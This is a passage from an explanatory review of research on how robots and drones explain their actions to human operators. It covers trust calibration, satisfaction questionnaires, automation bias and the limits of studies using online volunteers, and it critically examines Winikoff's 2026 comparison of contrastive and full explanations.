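In the study where participants watched an agent play *StarCraft II*, for example, causal explanations improved people's predictions without significantly increasing their trust.

### Asking people whether they are satisfied

In 2023, Robert Hoffman and colleagues published a set of questionnaires called *Measures for explainable AI*. On their satisfaction scale, people rate how strongly they agree that an explanation is, for example, satisfying, complete or detailed enough. In his 2026 study, Winikoff used questionnaires from the set to measure trust and the quality of explanations.

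The usual reliability check for a scale like this is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to the different questions rise and fall together. In its simplest form:

α = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them. Seven questions with an average correlation of 0.4 give an alpha of 2.8 ÷ 3.4, or 0.82. Three questions with the same correlation give only 0.67, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its questions are fairly weakly correlated. In Winikoff's study, every measure with several questions had an alpha of at least 0.8, which researchers generally consider good.

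Alpha doesn't show whether the same person would give the same score next week, or what the score measures. For example, someone who likes robots might agree with every statement about every explanation. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of accuracy, since participants in the study of simulated rescue robots showed no significant preference for explanations without invented facts.

In Winikoff's study, participants who saw two explanations side by side often clearly preferred one. But when each participant saw only one kind, the two groups' quality ratings did not differ significantly in any of six scenarios. People may rate any reasonable explanation as fine when they have nothing to compare it with. The groups had only about 35 people each, so the study could also have missed a small difference.

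Asking people whether they understand a system has the same weakness as asking whether they are satisfied. Winikoff took his question about understanding from a 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, whose title includes the warning "subjective measures can be misleading". Asking people to predict what the system will do is a better test, because their predictions can be checked against what it does.

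### Trust that matches the system

More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sort an operator's decisions by whether the system was right. An operator who overrides a correct recommendation trusts the system too little, and one who accepts a wrong recommendation trusts it too much. Overriding a wrong recommendation is correct unless the operator replaces it with another mistake. Chen and colleagues don't expect trust to rise whenever people learn more about a system, because trust should fall if the new information reveals that the system is unreliable.

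A single trust score can hide this. Suppose a drone makes 100 recommendations about whether to fly the next strip, 80 right and 20 wrong, and overriding a recommendation always produces the opposite decision.

| | Accepts a right recommendation | Accepts a wrong recommendation | Right decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 + 12 = 76 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

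With the explanations, the operator accepts 92 recommendations instead of 72 and makes four more right decisions, which suggests better trust and performance, but also accepts twice as many wrong recommendations. If a wrong flight can destroy the drone and a needless return wastes ten minutes, the operator is better off without the explanations.

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) studied trust in a robot that explains itself. In their online simulation, a robot scouted buildings for danger, and its human partner decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. Trusting a wrong report could be fatal in the game, and ignoring a correct one wasted time. Wang and colleagues reported that automatically generated explanations improved transparency, trust and team performance.

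Earlier studies found that explanations written by hand could help maintain trust in a robot that was not fully reliable. Whether that is good depends on which of the robot's reports people keep trusting. A robot like this reasons with probabilities, and a companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, argues that existing explanation programs did not make this reasoning understandable enough. A POMDP is a mathematical description of a task in which the robot cannot observe everything that matters. The partner needs some idea of the robot's uncertainty to decide when the gear is worth the delay.

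### How many reasons, and how much detail

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 participants examples of an automated system's decisions, with different kinds of explanation, and then tested how well they understood the system. According to Chiyah Garcia and colleagues' summary, answers to "why" and "why not" questions both increased understanding, but only answers to "why" questions increased trust.

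Chiyah Garcia and colleagues then tested how much an answer should contain. Their 21 participants all worked with software for underwater vehicles, some as operators and others as developers or engineers. Each watched three videos of a mission in which an operator asked a chat program about a vehicle's behaviour. The program drew its answers from a decision tree based on an expert's commentary.

One group of seven people saw several possible reasons in detail, for example that the vehicle was getting its position from GPS before a survey so that it would collect better data. Another group saw only the most likely reason, also in detail. The third saw several reasons in brief, such as "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix." The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7 except for trust.

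| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Satisfaction | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 77% | 68% | 72% |

Only the differences in understanding were statistically significant, and explanations that gave several brief reasons scored higher than both alternatives. This result is less certain than it looks because, judging by the size of the test statistics, the analysis seems to have treated each person's ratings of the three videos as if they came from different people. The result also relies on participants' ratings of their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could predict what a vehicle would do.

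The group given one reason may have trusted the vehicle least because they saw one explanation replace another in the second video, as new data changed the most likely reason for the vehicle's behaviour. The other two groups had seen both possibilities from the start. However, the group given one reason rated their understanding of how the vehicles work higher after each video, and by the third their rating was the highest. A longer study might have found a smaller disadvantage, or none.

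The preference for brief reasons contrasts with Kulesza and colleagues' experiment with song recommendations, where people learned most from explanations that were both detailed and complete. That experiment had too few participants for statistical tests. Its participants needed no special training, whereas the underwater specialists rated their knowledge of how the vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7 and probably didn't need to be told that a GPS fix improves the data. Both studies support including all the reasons, but how much to say about each may depend on what the operator already knows.

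### Keeping track of a mission by chat

An operator also needs to know what is happening now, what it means and what will probably happen next, which researchers call situation awareness. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) measured situation awareness in 16 people who followed an underwater vehicle using a chat window alongside a map and status table.

Participants watched a simulated mission at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused it at set moments to ask eight questions, such as how much of the mission was complete and whether the battery would last until the vehicle reached the recovery point. After each answer, participants said whether they had found it in the chat, on the map display or in both.

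On average, the participants answered 85% of the questions correctly. They used the chat for 6.3 of the eight questions and the map display for 3.9, although they had helped to develop the original display and had never used the chat before. Participants who used the chat more tended to answer more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for their preference for spatial diagrams. The correlation between using the map display and answering correctly was −0.58.

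Robb and colleagues take this as evidence that chat supports situation awareness, but they had no group using only the map display. People who followed the mission more quickly might also have learned the chat more quickly, or the chat might have been the easier place to find answers to these eight questions. Either would produce the same correlation, so the correlation doesn't show that an operator with chat does better than one without.

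This version of the chat gave facts about the mission and did not explain the vehicle's behaviour. One participant complained that it could report a "general electric fault" but could not explain what the fault was. Two others found some alerts too frequent or too long, or felt they were given too much information in general. The study is therefore better evidence that operators will use a chat window than that "why" answers help them.

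### Winikoff's comparison of full, contrastive and missing explanations

For his 2026 study, Winikoff recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly divided them into three groups. One received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations from his algorithm, and one received no explanation and was told only what the system did.

The study excluded 30 of its 161 responses because the participant failed at least one of two attention checks, and another 27 because the participant's answers to short and long questions about trust were inconsistent. Each of the remaining 104 people read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone.

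After each scenario, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. The two groups with explanations also rated those explanations. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive versions side by side and chose between them.

| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
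| Mixed the batter by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer and held supplies that it had not yet delivered | No significant preference |
| Flew towards the depot | It was not holding supplies and was not at the depot | No significant preference |

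In both cases where people preferred the full version, the contrastive one left out what most people would probably want to know, which was that the pancake was ready to flip in one case and that the drone's battery was low in the other. Winikoff suggests that the pancake explanation failed because participants hadn't been thinking of its foil, throwing the pancake. The charging explanation was meant to explain why the drone flew to the station instead of charging, but few people would wonder why a drone doesn't charge in mid-air.

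Median trust was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. For the robot, it was 3.5 out of 5 versus about 3.0 (*p* = 0.009), and for the drone, 3.67 versus about 3.2 (*p* = 0.042). The paper swaps the robot and drone medians for full explanations in a later comparison, but they are lower than the contrastive medians either way.

People who saw contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two scenarios, and felt they understood the robot better in the second. But testing six scenarios separately makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. A common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008. Only the result for confidence in the first scenario (*p* = 0.005) would meet it.

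Neither full nor contrastive explanations significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. Median trust without explanations was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, higher than with full explanations and lower than with contrastive ones, but these differences could be due to chance. In two scenarios, the spatula and the charging station, people who received the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none (*p* = 0.010 and 0.012). These two results concern confidence in particular actions, although Winikoff describes full explanations as reducing trust in the discussion.

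He suggests that the explanations may have been too long or too complex. Their content may also have given people something to object to. In the charging scenario, the drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer before it flew off to charge. Its full explanation mentioned the low battery and the lack of new requests, but not the waiting rescuer. A reader who had assumed that the drone was acting sensibly might reasonably have become less sure. In the two delivery scenarios, the full explanation cited a task to guide a rescuer, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies.

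All six actions were meant to be correct, so Winikoff treats higher trust as the better result. The study can't show whether contrastive explanations would also have increased trust when the system was wrong. Testing that would require scenarios with mistakes, such as a drone returning to the depot when it already holds the supplies.

People who trusted technology more before the scenarios also tended to trust the robot more (a correlation of 0.52) and the drone more (0.38). A company that compares two explanations on two groups of operators therefore needs to check that neither group trusted technology more from the start.

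Winikoff also describes a study of automated cars by Omeiza and colleagues (2021). Contrastive explanations did not significantly improve participants' understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but they made participants better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. They could therefore help investigators even if they don't improve passengers' understanding.

### When an explanation makes a mistake easier to accept

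A reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60% agreed to a plain request, and 93% agreed when she added "because I have to make copies", which everyone at a photocopier has to do. When she gave a real reason, that she was in a hurry, 94% agreed. When she had 20 pages, only the real reason increased agreement, from 24% to 42%.

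Eiband and colleagues tried something similar in 2019 with a program that recommended food. Their 30 participants received real explanations, empty ones or none, and the empty ones led to about as much trust as the real ones. The study was small, and the choice carried little risk. The photocopier experiment suggests that people pay more attention to a reason when agreeing is more inconvenient, so an operator responsible for an expensive drone might be harder to satisfy.

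Real explanations can also increase reliance on wrong decisions, as in the invented drone figures above. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether correct or not.

A system's good record can also lead people to accept its mistakes. *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface* describes an experiment in which people typed reports to a chat agent, which restated each one in more formal language for them to accept or reject. The agent's version was right 92% of the time, and some users accepted versions that were wrong. The researchers suspect that these users had grown used to the agent being right. An operator reading the drone's explanations is in much the same position, but the users in the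 experiment could check for mistakes more easily because they had written the original reports.

A system can tell the operator how uncertain it is. Chen and colleagues divide information about an agent into three levels. The first covers its current state, goals and plans, the second its reasoning, and the third what it expects to happen and how sure it is. They point out that an operator with little time may need only the first and third. For such an operator, "I plan to return now, and there is a 70% chance that I will reach home" may be more useful than a full account of the battery and the wind.

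Stating the chance of success works only if the figure is accurate. If a drone gives a 70% chance of getting home but does so on only half of those flights, operators will trust it too much. The figures also give operators more to read. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues' program labelled its reasons with high, medium or low confidence, but all three groups in the study saw the labels, so the study doesn't show whether they helped.

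Systems can also explain only when the operator asks. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2023) argue that constant explanations are unnecessary and can overload people. They propose a robot that instead estimates how much its user trusts it and chooses when to explain. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, which looks back on a research project funded by the U.S. military, reports only limited benefits from showing fixed explanations next to a system's answers. Many other teams in the same programme got better results when users could interact with explanations.

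Making people put in some effort can reduce their overreliance on AI. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that required people to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's recommendation or click to see it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that used a satisfaction questionnaire to choose between them would probably pick a less effective one.

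An operator who suspects nothing won't ask for an explanation, so the drone can also offer one unprompted when its action is unusual or its confidence is low, and stay quiet after an ordinary turn at the end of a strip.

Operators can also learn when a system tends to be wrong, but ordinary use gives them little practice. If an agent is right 92% of the time, a person who checks 25 answers will encounter only two mistakes on average, and may miss both. A training session can include many more mistakes, along with convincing but false explanations, and then show trainees which ones they accepted. The session also needs enough correct answers that operators don't learn to reject everything.

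### Volunteers and working operators

Most of the larger studies used online volunteers, who are easy to recruit in large numbers. Winikoff's participants had never worked with the robot or the drone and lost nothing if they wrongly trusted either one. The same was true of the people who rated Q-values and percentages as reasons for a robot's movements. Their answers show which explanations newcomers find clear, which matters for a household robot, but are weaker evidence about operators who supervise the same machine every day.

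Specialists can better judge whether an explanation suits the job, but there are few of them. Robb and colleagues' participants all worked on developing the product they were testing, so they were unlikely to have all the difficulties its customers have. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues recruited from industry and universities, but their participants only watched a video of someone else's questions and answers. They didn't run a mission or make any decisions after reading an explanation.

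Results from one group may not apply to the other. Extra detail helped people understand song recommendations but seemed to hinder underwater specialists. A research group at the University of Manitoba likewise found across its own studies that the usefulness of explanations depends heavily on the context and the individual user.

A 2019 study by Kaptein and colleagues, which Winikoff mentions, came closer to everyday use. It examined a long-term health-support program for children with type 1 diabetes. Explanations made the children less likely to follow the program's recommendations, and the researchers speculated that the explanations told the children things they already knew. A one-day experiment could easily miss an effect like this, because explanations that help at first may become tedious with repetition.

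A company with a fleet of drones could test explanations by showing them to its operators on a random half of flights and comparing what the operators do next. Collecting enough wrong recommendations would be the hard part. If one in 50 recommendations were wrong, the company would need about 5,000 recommendations to collect 100 mistakes, 50 with explanations and 50 without. It could collect the same number within days by planting mistakes in a simulator, but operators who know that nothing can crash may be less careful than in the field.
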